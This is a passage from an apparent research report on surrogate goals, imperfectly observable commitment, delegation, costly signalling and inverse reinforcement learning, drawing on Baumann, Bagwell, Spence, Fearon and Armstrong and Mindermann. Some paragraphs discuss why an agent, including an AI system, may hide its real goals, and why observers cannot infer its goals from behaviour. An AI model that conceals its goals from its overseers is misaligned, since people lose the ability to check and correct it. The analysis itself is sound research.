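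So far Bob has formed a view of Alice in particular, but many threateners rely on what people in general dislike. Baumann points out that a man in a fight assumes a punch in the face will hurt because everybody dislikes being punched in the face, without having studied his opponent. An opponent who says he minds a light tap on the chest even more will not persuade him, because the claim is psychologically implausible and nobody else shares the preference.

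Baumann concludes that an agent in this position can't introduce a surrogate goal alone. Most of the population, or at least a large part of it, would have to endorse the goal and react accordingly. He thinks this may partly explain why people rarely seem to have surrogate goals.

The illustration gives a rough idea of how large that part might have to be. If Bob can't tell who has adopted the goal, his confidence that any one target has it equals the share of the population that has adopted it. With a sphere that costs 20 to make, more than 83% of people must adopt the goal before he changes his threats. Until then, adopters get no benefit. Once the share is high enough, the people who haven't adopted the goal do best, because Bob threatens them with spheres that they don't mind. Each person would therefore rather leave the adopting to others, which makes the threshold hard to reach and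 hard to stay above.

People would also have to coordinate on which surrogate goals to adopt. Baumann imagines that Alice has relatives who don't want her to die, and that they each adopt a different, unrelated surrogate goal. A threat against Alice's surrogate goal would then pressure only Alice, while a threat to kill her would pressure the whole family, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. But if people whose original goals only partly overlap all choose the same surrogate goal, some may lose money to threats that would previously have been aimed at others.

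Baumann proposes matching every original goal with a surrogate so that goals that were close together stay close and goals that were far apart stay far apart. He doesn't know how a population would agree on such a scheme. Some members might also cheat by choosing a rarer surrogate goal, hoping to attract fewer threats.

### Harms that a surrogate cannot copy

Even against an opponent who sincerely hates being tapped, the punch has another advantage over the tap, because it may knock him out and keep him from hitting back. Baumann says it is very hard to reproduce such side effects with a surrogate goal. The opponent would have to lie down after a tap for as long as a real punch might have kept him down, and the attacker could do him real harm while he lay there.

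Schelling distinguishes hurting people to influence their choices from using brute force to overcome their strength, and notes that some acts do both. A stunning blow disables a man regardless of what he wants, but a captor who needs him to walk to jail must use a painful hold, which works only because the man wants to avoid the pain. A surrogate goal could in principle replace the pain of the hold, but not the effect of the blow. Schelling describes hostages as the power to hurt in its purest form, so a surrogate should be easier to find for hostage-taking than for a battle.

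Side effects also change how much a threatener loses by carrying out a threat. If Alice is Bob's business rival, her death would rid him of a competitor. Suppose this is worth 15 to him. His net loss from killing her falls from 40 to 25, and his average gain from a death threat rises from 30 to 37.5. He now needs to be 96% confident in her surrogate goal, instead of 83%, to prefer the sphere threat, which loses him 20 if he carries it out. If her death were worth more than 40 to him, he would want to kill her whether or not she paid, and no surrogate goal would protect her.

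The same difficulty could arise in the advertising example from Oesterheld and colleagues. The competitor would spend $100 whether it advertised or burned the money, but only advertising could win it customers.

### Why an adopter may want to hide its new goal

Before Alice adopts the surrogate goal, she wants Bob to know about it. Baumann observes that once she has adopted it, she has a strong incentive to keep it secret, because anyone who learns that she dreads platinum spheres can threaten her with one. He concludes that she will find it easier to announce the change before she makes it.

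The strength of this incentive depends on how attractive the surrogate threat is. If Bob will make one threat in any case, and Alice's new goals rank a sphere as exactly as bad as death, she has no reason to care which he chooses. But the sphere may need to have a low cost to overcome his doubts, and a low-cost threat can attract people who would never have threatened her life. Someone for whom killing her would cost 120 would lose 10 on average by threatening to do so, so he doesn't. But if he is sure that she is an adopter, he can earn 40 on average by threatening a sphere that costs 20. The low cost that persuades Bob to change his threat therefore also gives Alice a reason to hide her new goal from everyone else.

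An announcement made after the change may even make her less believable. If adopters prefer to keep quiet and pretenders gain by speaking up, someone who volunteers that she hates platinum spheres is more likely to be a pretender.

Announcing the change in advance creates a different problem, because Alice still has only her original goals at that point, and they are best served if Bob believes her and she changes nothing. If he accepts the announcement, she no longer has a reason to go through with it. Bob can work this out, so he needs evidence that she will make the change, or a way to check afterwards that doesn't rely on her cooperation.

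Baumann suggests that developers could give an AI system a surrogate goal from the start. The system then has no earlier goals to change, and its developer, who doesn't share the surrogate goal, has no motive to keep it secret. The developer would still be tempted to announce a surrogate goal without building it in.

Baumann also describes a dormant surrogate goal, which takes effect only when somebody makes a threat. Until then, Alice keeps her original goals and still wants Bob to know what a threat would trigger. She would need a mechanism that distinguishes threats from ordinary offers of trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. Bob would also have to believe the mechanism exists before seeing it work.

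## Commitments that others see badly or not at all

Suppose Bob can check whether Alice really dreads platinum spheres, but the check gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred. Under the usual assumptions of game theory, this check can be useless to Alice, even though it is almost as accurate as a perfect one. Economists have argued since the 1990s about how seriously to take that result.

### A one per cent error

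Models of commitment used to assume that one party moves first and the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when only the first assumption holds. His example has two competing firms, a leader and a follower. The leader chooses a large output (S) or a moderate one (C), and the follower gives way (S) or stands firm (C). The leader's payoff is listed first in each pair of payoffs.

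| | Follower gives way (S) | Follower stands firm (C) |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and stands firm, so each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the follower gives way if the leader plays S and stands firm if it plays C. The leader therefore plays S, which gives it 5 instead of 4, and the follower gets 2.

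Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will treat any report of C as an error and give way. The leader can then get 6 by playing C, so it has a reason not to play S. If the follower is instead certain that the leader plays C, it will ignore reports of S, and the leader would only lose by playing S. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises therefore has the leader playing C, however small the chance of error.

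Alice's problem has much the same structure. Here S is adopting the surrogate goal, C is pretending to adopt it, and Bob "gives way" by threatening the sphere. Alice prefers to pretend whatever Bob does, as long as adopting the goal has some small drawback of its own, and Bob wants to threaten the sphere only if she has adopted the goal. If Bob were certain that she had, he would blame any failed check on the check itself, so she could safely pretend.

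### Why some unreliability helps

Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. Van Damme and Hurkens, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), showed that his game also has an equilibrium close to full commitment, in which the leader plays S 99% of the time when the error is 1%.

Out of 10,000 such games, the leader plays S in 9,900 and C in 100. The follower receives 99 false reports of C and 99 true ones, so a report of C is right half the time. After such a report, the follower expects a payoff of 2.5 from either response, and it gives way about 49% of the time. It always gives way after a report of S. The leader then averages 4.99 from either S or C, so it is willing to mix them. The follower has a reason to pay attention to the reports because the leader occasionally does play C.

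Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium of Bagwell's example. When 1% of the reports are wrong, the game also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets a payoff of about 4.01. The equilibrium near full commitment exists as long as the reports are at least 75% accurate.

| Accuracy of the reports | Leader's payoff in its best equilibrium |
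|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 4.88 |
| 80% | 4.67 |
| 75% | 4.50 |
| Between 50% and 75% | 4 |

So in its best equilibrium the leader loses little to small errors, but below 75% accuracy its advantage disappears at once.

It is less clear whether players would reach that equilibrium. The leader is indifferent between S and C, so its own payoffs give it no reason to choose S exactly 99% of the time. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, modelled populations of players who gradually switch to strategies that do well. Most of the processes they studied could end with no commitment, and in typical cases this was the only possible long-run outcome. In one family of models, where players occasionally experiment at random, a population of more than 100 is enough to produce this outcome when the error is 1%. Only one process led exclusively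 to commitment, and it relied on information that Oechssler and Schlag considered unrealistically good.

They also mention a result of Adolph's that is more encouraging for the leader, which is that leaders can commit again if they sometimes make mistakes carrying out their plans. Suppose a leader who intends to play S slips and plays C 2% of the time, while the reports are still wrong 1% of the time. In 10,000 games there are 198 true reports of C and 98 false ones. The follower now does best to believe a report of C and stand firm, which gives the leader a reason to intend S every time.

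Hidden goals can have the same effect as slips. If 2% of leaders privately preferred C and always played it, the figures would be identical. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that in practice a follower nearly always has some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. The follower therefore has a reason to look, and the leader can benefit from being seen. On this view, Bagwell's result requires a follower that is already sure what it will see, which is an odd assumption when the leader's goals cannot be observed.

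### Glimpses, costs and samples

An observer may also see perfectly on some occasions and not at all on others. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a game like this, in which the leader gets 7 by committing if the follower gives way and 6 if there is no commitment. A follower that sees nothing has to act on what it expects. If it expects commitment and gives way, a leader that has secretly failed to commit gets 10, but that leader gets only 6 if the follower sees what it has done. When the chance of being seen is 75%, cheating brings an average of 7, which is no more than committing does. At 75% or above, the leader can therefore commit without randomising and get the full 7, while at two thirds or below it gets 6. A follower that sees the move itself cannot explain it away, as Bagwell's follower can always do with an unwelcome report.

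A follower may have to pay to observe the leader's move. If it is already certain what the leader has done, it won't pay even a small amount to confirm it, and a leader that knows nobody is looking has no reason to keep its commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games a small cost of observation leaves the leader no better off than if its move were invisible. The result weakens when players are less than fully rational, because the follower is then uncertain what the leader has done and has a reason to look. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how much to spend on accuracy and finds an equilibrium with randomisation that preserves the full value of commitment.

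Some commitments are to a frequency, which a single action cannot reveal. Alice, as an adopter, is supposed to give in to sphere threats about as often as she gave in to death threats, and Bob can learn that frequency only by counting. With Bagwell's payoffs, if the follower knew that the leader played S slightly more than half the time, it would give way, and the leader would average almost 5.5, better than the 5 it gets by always playing S. But if the follower has seen only 11 earlier games, and gives way if the leader played S in most of them, a leader that plays S half the time fails to convince it half the time and averages 4.5. A leader that plays S 80% of the time convinces it about 99% of the time and averages 5.18.

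*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies this problem in general. The commitment that would be best if followers could watch forever can be far from the best when they have a limited number of observations. But in one of the paper's examples, a zero-sum game, sampling errors lead the follower to respond in ways that favour the leader.

The follower may prefer not to see the leader's move at all. In Bagwell's game, the follower's payoff is 2 when it sees the move and 4 when the leader knows that it can't. A target that cannot receive a threat is in a similar position. In the bargaining experiment in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), participants could commit to not seeing the other player's demand. They learned to do so, but only after a long time.

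### Noisy commitment in the laboratory

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure as his and payoffs in German marks. A leader who played S got 4.80 if the follower gave way and 1.60 if not, while a leader who played C got 6.40 or 3.20 in the same two cases. Leaders wrote their choices on stickers inside envelopes and drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. Followers responded before opening the envelope, and nobody met the same partner twice.

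| Accuracy of the reports | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 99%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

A 10% error at first discouraged leaders from playing S, much as Bagwell would predict, but they returned to it as they gained experience. Bagwell's equilibrium also requires followers to ignore the reports and always stand firm, but followers stood firm in only 16 of their 212 decisions after a report of S. They mostly treated the report as if it were the action, and leaders learned to rely on this. Huck and Müller think the participants under perfect observation got bored and began to experiment, so the slightly lower figure there probably has nothing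 to do with accuracy.

The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that a little noise destroys commitment in practice. It is weaker evidence for the randomising equilibrium, because followers saw too few reports of C to give a good test of how they respond. The participants also knew the payoffs and the exact error rate, but Bob would not know these for a check on Alice's goals.

*Noisy leadership* (Gueth, Muller and Spiegel, 2006) reports an experiment in which followers saw the leader's output either perfectly or not at all. The leaders' advantage grew only weakly with the chance of being seen, and it was smaller than theory predicts. Followers who saw the leader's output tended to produce slightly more than was best for them, apparently to punish leaders for exploiting their position, and leaders became more cautious.

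### Agents with secret instructions

Bagwell's leader commits to an action, whereas Alice commits to a goal. Economists have studied commitments to goals as strategic delegation, in which a principal hands its decisions to an agent and pays the agent in a way that gives it different goals from the principal's.

If both firms in Bagwell's table choose at the same moment, the first firm can hire a manager and offer a bonus for large output that is big enough to make the manager always choose S. If the rival can read the contract, it gives way, and the first firm gets 5 minus the manager's pay, instead of 4. *Observable Contracts* (1991) proves that when both sides can delegate and everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve on it without making someone else worse off.

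If the contract is secret, the rival responds to the contract it expects, not the actual one. With the rival's response fixed, the firm gets 1 more from a manager who chooses C than from one who chooses S. It therefore has no reason to offer the bonus, and the rival can work this out. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts cannot change the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. A developer who is tempted to announce a surrogate goal without building it in has the same incentive as this firm.

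Katz thought those conditions would usually fail. A contract may contain terms that exist only to motivate the agent or share risk, and these can commit the agent as a side effect. The rival can believe in such terms without seeing them, because the principal had its own reasons for including them. A fear of platinum spheres has no such independent purpose, so Alice can't easily get others to believe in it this way.

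Secret contracts can also work when one side moves first and the agent's instructions are a threat to refuse. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, consider a proposer who divides $6 by offering the responder either $1 (a low offer) or $5 (a high offer) and keeping the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder without an agent accepts $1, so the proposer makes the low offer. The responder can instead hire an agent under one of two contracts. A tough contract pays the agent for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and a weak contract pays it for accepting either offer. The proposer can see that there is an agent but cannot see the contract.

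The proposer does better with the high offer if the chance of a tough contract is at least 80%. In one equilibrium the proposer thinks the chance is that high and makes the high offer. The agent accepts, so the responder loses nothing from the toughness and has no reason to remove it. In another equilibrium the responder doesn't hire anyone, because the proposer would assume any agent was weak. Koçkesen and Ok find the second equilibrium implausible, because nobody would pay for an agent only to have it accept the $1 they could have accepted themselves. The proposer should therefore infer from the hiring that the contract is tough.

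Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also find that secret delegation can benefit the principal. This depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to find out. A side deal can also undo delegation, just as Schelling's house seller could use one to undo the buyer's bet. *Commitments with Third Parties* shows that a principal gains nothing from using an agent if all three parties can keep talking and renegotiate.

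In experiments, proposers did not draw the inference that Koçkesen and Ok recommend. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders whose delegation was unobserved got a smaller share, because proposers expected their agents to be more willing to accept tough offers. Participants may also lie about delegating. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could say that a third party had chosen the offer, and responders couldn't check. A significant number of proposers chose the offer themselves but claimed to have delegated the choice.

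### Preferences shaped by evolution

Evolution, like a principal who deliberately chooses an agent's goals, can produce goals that differ from the interests they serve. In models of the evolution of preferences, people act on their preferences, but how many descendants they have depends on a separate payoff called fitness. A preference that sometimes makes people sacrifice fitness can still spread if it changes how others behave.

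Suppose pairs of people meet once, and each person can cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get a fitness of 4 each, and two defectors get 2 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 6. Everyone starts as a defector. Then a few people appear who want to cooperate with anyone likely to cooperate in return.

If everyone can see each other's preferences, the newcomers defect against defectors and get 2, but can cooperate with each other and get 4, so their numbers grow. If nobody can see preferences, a newcomer cannot pick out the others and gains nothing from the new preference. One who cooperated anyway would mostly get 0. Ely and Yilankaya (2001) showed in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* that when preferences are invisible, evolution leads to a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, as if everyone had cared about fitness.

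In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) varied how visible players' preferences are to each other. With full visibility, a stable outcome must be efficient, so mutual defection is not stable. With no visibility, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, and every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by deviating alone, is stable. When nobody randomises, these results also hold for nearly full and nearly zero visibility, except that even a very small chance of seeing others' preferences can destabilise an inefficient strict equilibrium.

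In the example, suppose each person has a 10% chance of recognising the other's preferences, and newcomers are keen enough to cooperate whenever they recognise another newcomer. Cooperating lowers a person's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 4, so when two newcomers meet, each gets 2.2 on average. In every other pairing, each person still gets 2.

This is a much better result for commitment than Bagwell's, but it relies on the assumption, which Alice cannot make, that when people see a preference at all, they see the real one. A defector who looked like a newcomer would get 6 whenever a newcomer mistook it for another newcomer and cooperated, and could spread in turn.

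### Emotions that show

The economist Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) argues that human emotions are commitments of this kind, and that they work because other people can see them. In one example, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he will let the matter drop, so Smith can safely steal the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be outraged and go to court anyway, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will never have to spend the $300.

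The outrage protects Jones only if Smith can detect it beforehand. Frank points to blushing, tone of voice and facial muscles that most people can't move at will. These signs accompany the emotion whether or not the person wants to show it, unlike signals that someone deliberately sends by giving something up. They are unreliable, but Frank's argument requires only that they be harder to produce for a pretender than for someone who feels the emotion.

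Frank also allows for the effort of reading other people, which lets some cheats survive. With the payoffs from the last example, suppose that cooperators can be sure of finding another cooperator by inspecting possible partners and giving up 1 from their payoff, which leaves them with 3. A cooperator who instead trusts the first person they meet gets 4 if that person cooperates and 0 otherwise, so trusting is better when more than 75% of people are cooperators. Above that level nobody inspects, and cheats prosper. Once the share of cooperators falls below 75%, they start inspecting again, and cheats can deal only with each other. The population settles at about 75% cooperators and 25% cheats.

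## Showing goals through costly actions

In Frank's account, honest people blush involuntarily. An agent without such involuntary signs has to persuade others by what it chooses to say and do, which a pretender can copy. An action is evidence of a goal only if agents with that goal are more likely to take it than agents without it.

### What talk can show

Alice's announcement that she dreads platinum spheres is cheap talk, because she loses nothing by making it, true or false, and it doesn't bind her. Bob learns nothing from it, since she would say the same whether or not she had adopted the goal. More generally, Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT game theory course, that no equilibrium is informative if the speaker always wants the listener to answer yes. Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the speaker, so the speaker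 has no reason to say anything meaningful.

Talk can convey some information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an informed sender will then reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose a branch manager knows how much money the branch needs, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Head office wants to give exactly that amount, the manager wants 10 more, and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. If head office believed exact figures, a manager who needed 40 would ask for 50.

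The manager can still say "low" for needs below 30 and "high" for the rest. Head office responds with the average for each range, 15 or 65. A manager who needs exactly 30 would like 40, equally far from 15 and 65. Anyone who needs less prefers 15, and anyone who needs more prefers 65, so nobody gains by lying. But head office learns much less than the manager knows. If the manager wanted 25 more than the branch needed, head office would learn nothing even from this rough message.

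A speaker who wants the same thing regardless of the truth can sometimes still give useful information by comparing options. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer can believe the seller about which good is better, though not a claim that both are excellent, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a family that doubts a kidnapper is willing to kill might believe him when he says he prefers cash to a car. Wolitzky cautions that such results may be fragile. The seller earns the same from either good, so a slight private preference for selling one could determine what he says.

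### The separating condition

A costly action may reveal an agent's type when talk cannot, but only if it would cost other types too much to imitate. Spence (1973) worked this out in *Job Market Signaling* for employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. In his example, half the applicants could have a productivity of 1 and the other half 2. Education does not raise anyone's productivity, but each unit of it costs the more productive group half a unit and the others a full unit.

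Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it. A more productive applicant would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive group studies, so employers find their beliefs about education were right. The same happens at any required level between 1 and 2 units. Below 1 everybody would study, and above 2 nobody would.

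Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because each type acts differently and so reveals itself. It can be wasteful. If education didn't exist, employers would pay everyone the average productivity of 1.5, and both groups would be better off than they are when the requirement is 1.5 units of education. A productive applicant can't escape this by skipping education, because employers would assume they were unproductive.

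Spence's applicants differ in what the signal costs them, but signallers can also face the same cost and differ in what they gain from being believed. Suppose two states make the same threat over a piece of territory. One is resolved, meaning it would fight if its neighbour refused to withdraw, and the other is bluffing. The resolved state cares more about the territory, so convincing the neighbour is worth 50 to it but only 30 to the bluffer. Either can first spend money on something useless but visible.

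| Amount spent | Resolved state's net gain if the neighbour is convinced | Bluffer's net gain if the neighbour is convinced | Who would spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 10 | Both |
| 40 | 10 | −10 | Only the resolved state |
| 60 | −10 | −30 | Neither |

Spending any amount between 30 and 50 distinguishes the resolved state from the bluffer. Spending 31 works as well as spending 49, so the resolved state would prefer to spend as little above 30 as possible. If the bluffer had more to gain than the resolved state, no amount would work. Surrogate goals have this problem because a pretender gains at least as much from Bob's belief as an adopter does.

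A payment too small to separate the types can still shift the neighbour's estimate. Suppose the neighbour thinks 10% of states making such threats are resolved, and would give way if its estimate were above 20%. In one equilibrium, all 10 resolved states in every 100 pay 20 to send the signal, and so do 40 of the 90 bluffers. Seeing the payment doubles the neighbour's estimate to exactly 20%, though four out of five of the states that paid are bluffing. The neighbour then gives way two thirds of the time, so a bluffer that pays 20 gets back 20 on average and is indifferent between paying and not paying.

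### Whether honest agents have to pay

Biologists once held that a signal must burden honest senders, as a heavy tail burdens a healthy peacock. The separating condition requires only that dishonest senders would lose more by sending the signal than they would gain. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two ideas against each other with 196 students in Budapest. A computer secretly labelled each sender high or low quality, and the sender chose one of two symbols to show a receiver. Every sender wanted the receiver to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints, but the receiver gained only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing the rest.

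The researchers varied how much more one symbol cost than the other. When the two cost the same, senders' choices matched their quality 49% of the time, no better than chance. The rate was 56% when one symbol cost everyone 1,500 forints more, and 71% when it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more. The researchers separately varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints to use the expensive symbol, used it for free or received 100 forints for using it. The rates were 60%, 57% and 59%, which did not differ significantly.

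The experiment supports Spence's condition over the older idea, although the students fell well short of full separation. Even when the costs differed as the condition requires, receivers made the correct decision only 58% of the time. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders were using the cheap symbol, but so were about a third of high-quality senders.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

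In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a state to make a threat costly. A state sinks costs when it spends something it can't recover whatever happens next, like the useless spending in the table. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty if it backs down, with no penalty if the other side gives way. A leader can do this by making a public threat that voters will remember and punish the leader for abandoning. Fearon calls this punishment an audience cost.

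A sunk cost shows which type a state already is, whereas a large enough penalty for backing down can change what it will do, as the bond did in the threat game. Suppose the bluffer in the earlier example would lose 35 by fighting, but its leader has made a public threat and would lose 40 in support at home by backing down. The state will now fight if the neighbour refuses.

Suppose nine neighbours in ten give way to a believable threat and the tenth refuses regardless. The former bluffer gains 30 in nine disputes out of ten and loses 35 in the tenth, an average gain of 23.5. If sinking 40 had been the only way to convince anyone, it would have stayed out of the dispute and gained nothing. Tying its hands makes it better off on average, but one such dispute in ten now ends in a war that would not otherwise have happened. In Fearon's model, too, leaders do better on average by tying their hands,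 even though the ability to do so raises the risk of war. They never bluff with either signal in equilibrium, and Fearon admits to being puzzled that real leaders sometimes do.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's two mechanisms, sunk costs and tied hands, are an incomplete list. A state bears sunk costs now, whatever it does later, while tied hands impose a future cost that depends on what it does. Quek adds the other two combinations. Instalment costs fall in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. Reducible costs fall now, but the state recovers some of their value if it carries out its threat. Packing a suitcase during a quarrel is similar, because it takes effort now but leaves less to do if the person goes.

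Quek uses reducible costs to explain why small gestures sometimes impress an opponent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war, though neither would have helped win a battle. The hospital report reached Nikita Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. But it arrived with news that American forces had gone to a higher state of alert and that Washington was close to invading Cuba, so its separate influence is impossible to measure.

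### How audiences respond

In December 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely an imaginary Country X was to carry out its threat to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of signal, with its cost set at one of three levels on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated the likelihood from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Signal | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
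|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs raised the average rating by 0.85 points, and a high penalty for backing down raised it by 0.46. Low costs of either kind did not raise the ratings, which were if anything slightly lower than for a threat without costs. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to bear the cost of a better one. At the low level, only reducible costs raised the ratings.

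Comparisons between rows need care because a threat with no cost should be the same in every row, yet its rating varies from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because Quek described the costs in different words. That spread is larger than the effect of high sunk costs. The participants also had nothing at stake and were rating a simplified story about unnamed countries with no history.

Experiments with money at stake have given less support to sunk costs as a signal of resolve. Quek describes an earlier study of his in which participants assigned a high level of resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But their opponents were just as likely to back down without the signal as with it.

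In *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley 2024), participants sent promises that took varying amounts of effort. Recipients trusted promises that took more effort more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients didn't think these promises were more likely to be sincere. People may therefore respond to effort for some reason other than the inference Spence and Fearon had in mind.

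Politicians seem to respond to both of Fearon's signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that each signal affected how resolved they thought a state was, as it did for the public. The size of the effect depended on their outlook on foreign policy. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) likewise object that most models treat the meaning of costly signals as obvious to any observer. A sender who gives up something worth 40 may not convince an observer who values it at only 10.

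The historical record is harder to interpret because real signals nearly always mix several kinds of cost. Mobilising an army uses up money that can't be recovered, but it also makes victory more likely and so makes fighting more attractive. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen crises between great powers, which found little sign that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. This suggests that audience costs don't commonly explain how crises end, but Fearon's logic could still hold where an opponent can see that backing down would be ruinous for the side that made the threat.

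CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four kinds of cost to AI policy. For example, a company that publicly promises to test its models ties its hands, and a government that builds test facilities sinks costs. CSET warns that companies and governments may count these costs differently and so misread each other. These signals must also meet Spence's condition. If a careless developer would want the same test facility for commercial reasons, building one is weak evidence that its owner is careful.

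### Many goals behind one pattern of behaviour

An observer who can't rely on deliberate signals might try to work out an agent's goals from the rest of its behaviour. Computer scientists call one version of this inverse reinforcement learning. The observer looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that the agent's behaviour would maximise. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that the problem always has too many solutions. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because every action then scores the same, and many less trivial rewards usually fit too. They suggested preferring rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives, but this is a rule of thumb for choosing among rewards that fit equally well.

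Alice's surrogate goal, for example, changes her utility function from U to U + V, where V depends only on whether the sphere exists. On an ordinary day, nothing she can do affects the chance of a sphere, so V adds the same amount to every option and she makes the same choices as she would under U. Designers want this because a surrogate goal should leave behaviour unchanged when nobody makes a threat, a requirement known as non-interference. The better a surrogate goal meets this requirement, the less Bob can learn about the goal by watching Alice.

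Ng and Russell assumed that the agent pursues its goals perfectly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in their 2018 paper *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Suppose Bob has made nine threats, met nine refusals and carried out none of them. He may dislike violence, or he may want to do harm but lose his nerve each time, in which case he will be much more dangerous with a bolder accomplice. His behaviour depends on both what he wants and how well he pursues it, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. At the extremes, he could be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what he did, or perfectly irrational and want the opposite but always fail.

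Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't help an observer identify its goals, because absurd explanations, such as that the agent is perfectly irrational, can be about as simple as sensible ones. The observer has to add assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour, and the behaviour itself can't supply them. People do this constantly, and mostly successfully, by assuming that others are built much as they are. The problem is more serious when an observer has little reason to think that an agent resembles anyone it has met before.

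A later paper, *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch, 2021), considers an agent that usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, according to a known formula. How often it picks the worse action reveals how much less it values that action. Under the standard version of the formula, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time values A one unit more, and one that does so 88% of the time values it two units more. Under these strong assumptions, the paper proves that an observer who sees the agent pursue the same goals in two sufficiently different environments can work out its whole reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

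That is an advance on Ng and Russell, but it depends on having the right formula for the link between goals and behaviour. In a 2024 paper on the sensitivity of inverse reinforcement learning to misspecification, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even a very mild error in the assumed link can lead to a very large error in the inferred goals. No formula can recover a preference about spheres from environments where the agent's choices never affect them.

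### Threats an agent has never faced

Everyday behaviour is weakest as evidence about what matters in the threat game, because a threatener that would carry out its threat and one that would drop it may act identically until the target refuses. An observer learns nothing from a year of peaceful conduct if both types would have lived peacefully, just as the chain store's reputation stayed at 10% while entrants kept away. Bob is in the same position with Alice until somebody threatens her with a sphere.

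Spence noticed a similar problem in job markets. If employers' beliefs keep some applicants away, they never get the data that might prove those beliefs wrong. Suppose every threatener assumes that professed surrogate goals are fake and threatens the original goals instead. None of them will see how an agent that really has a surrogate goal responds to a threat against it, so they will keep making the assumption even if it is false.

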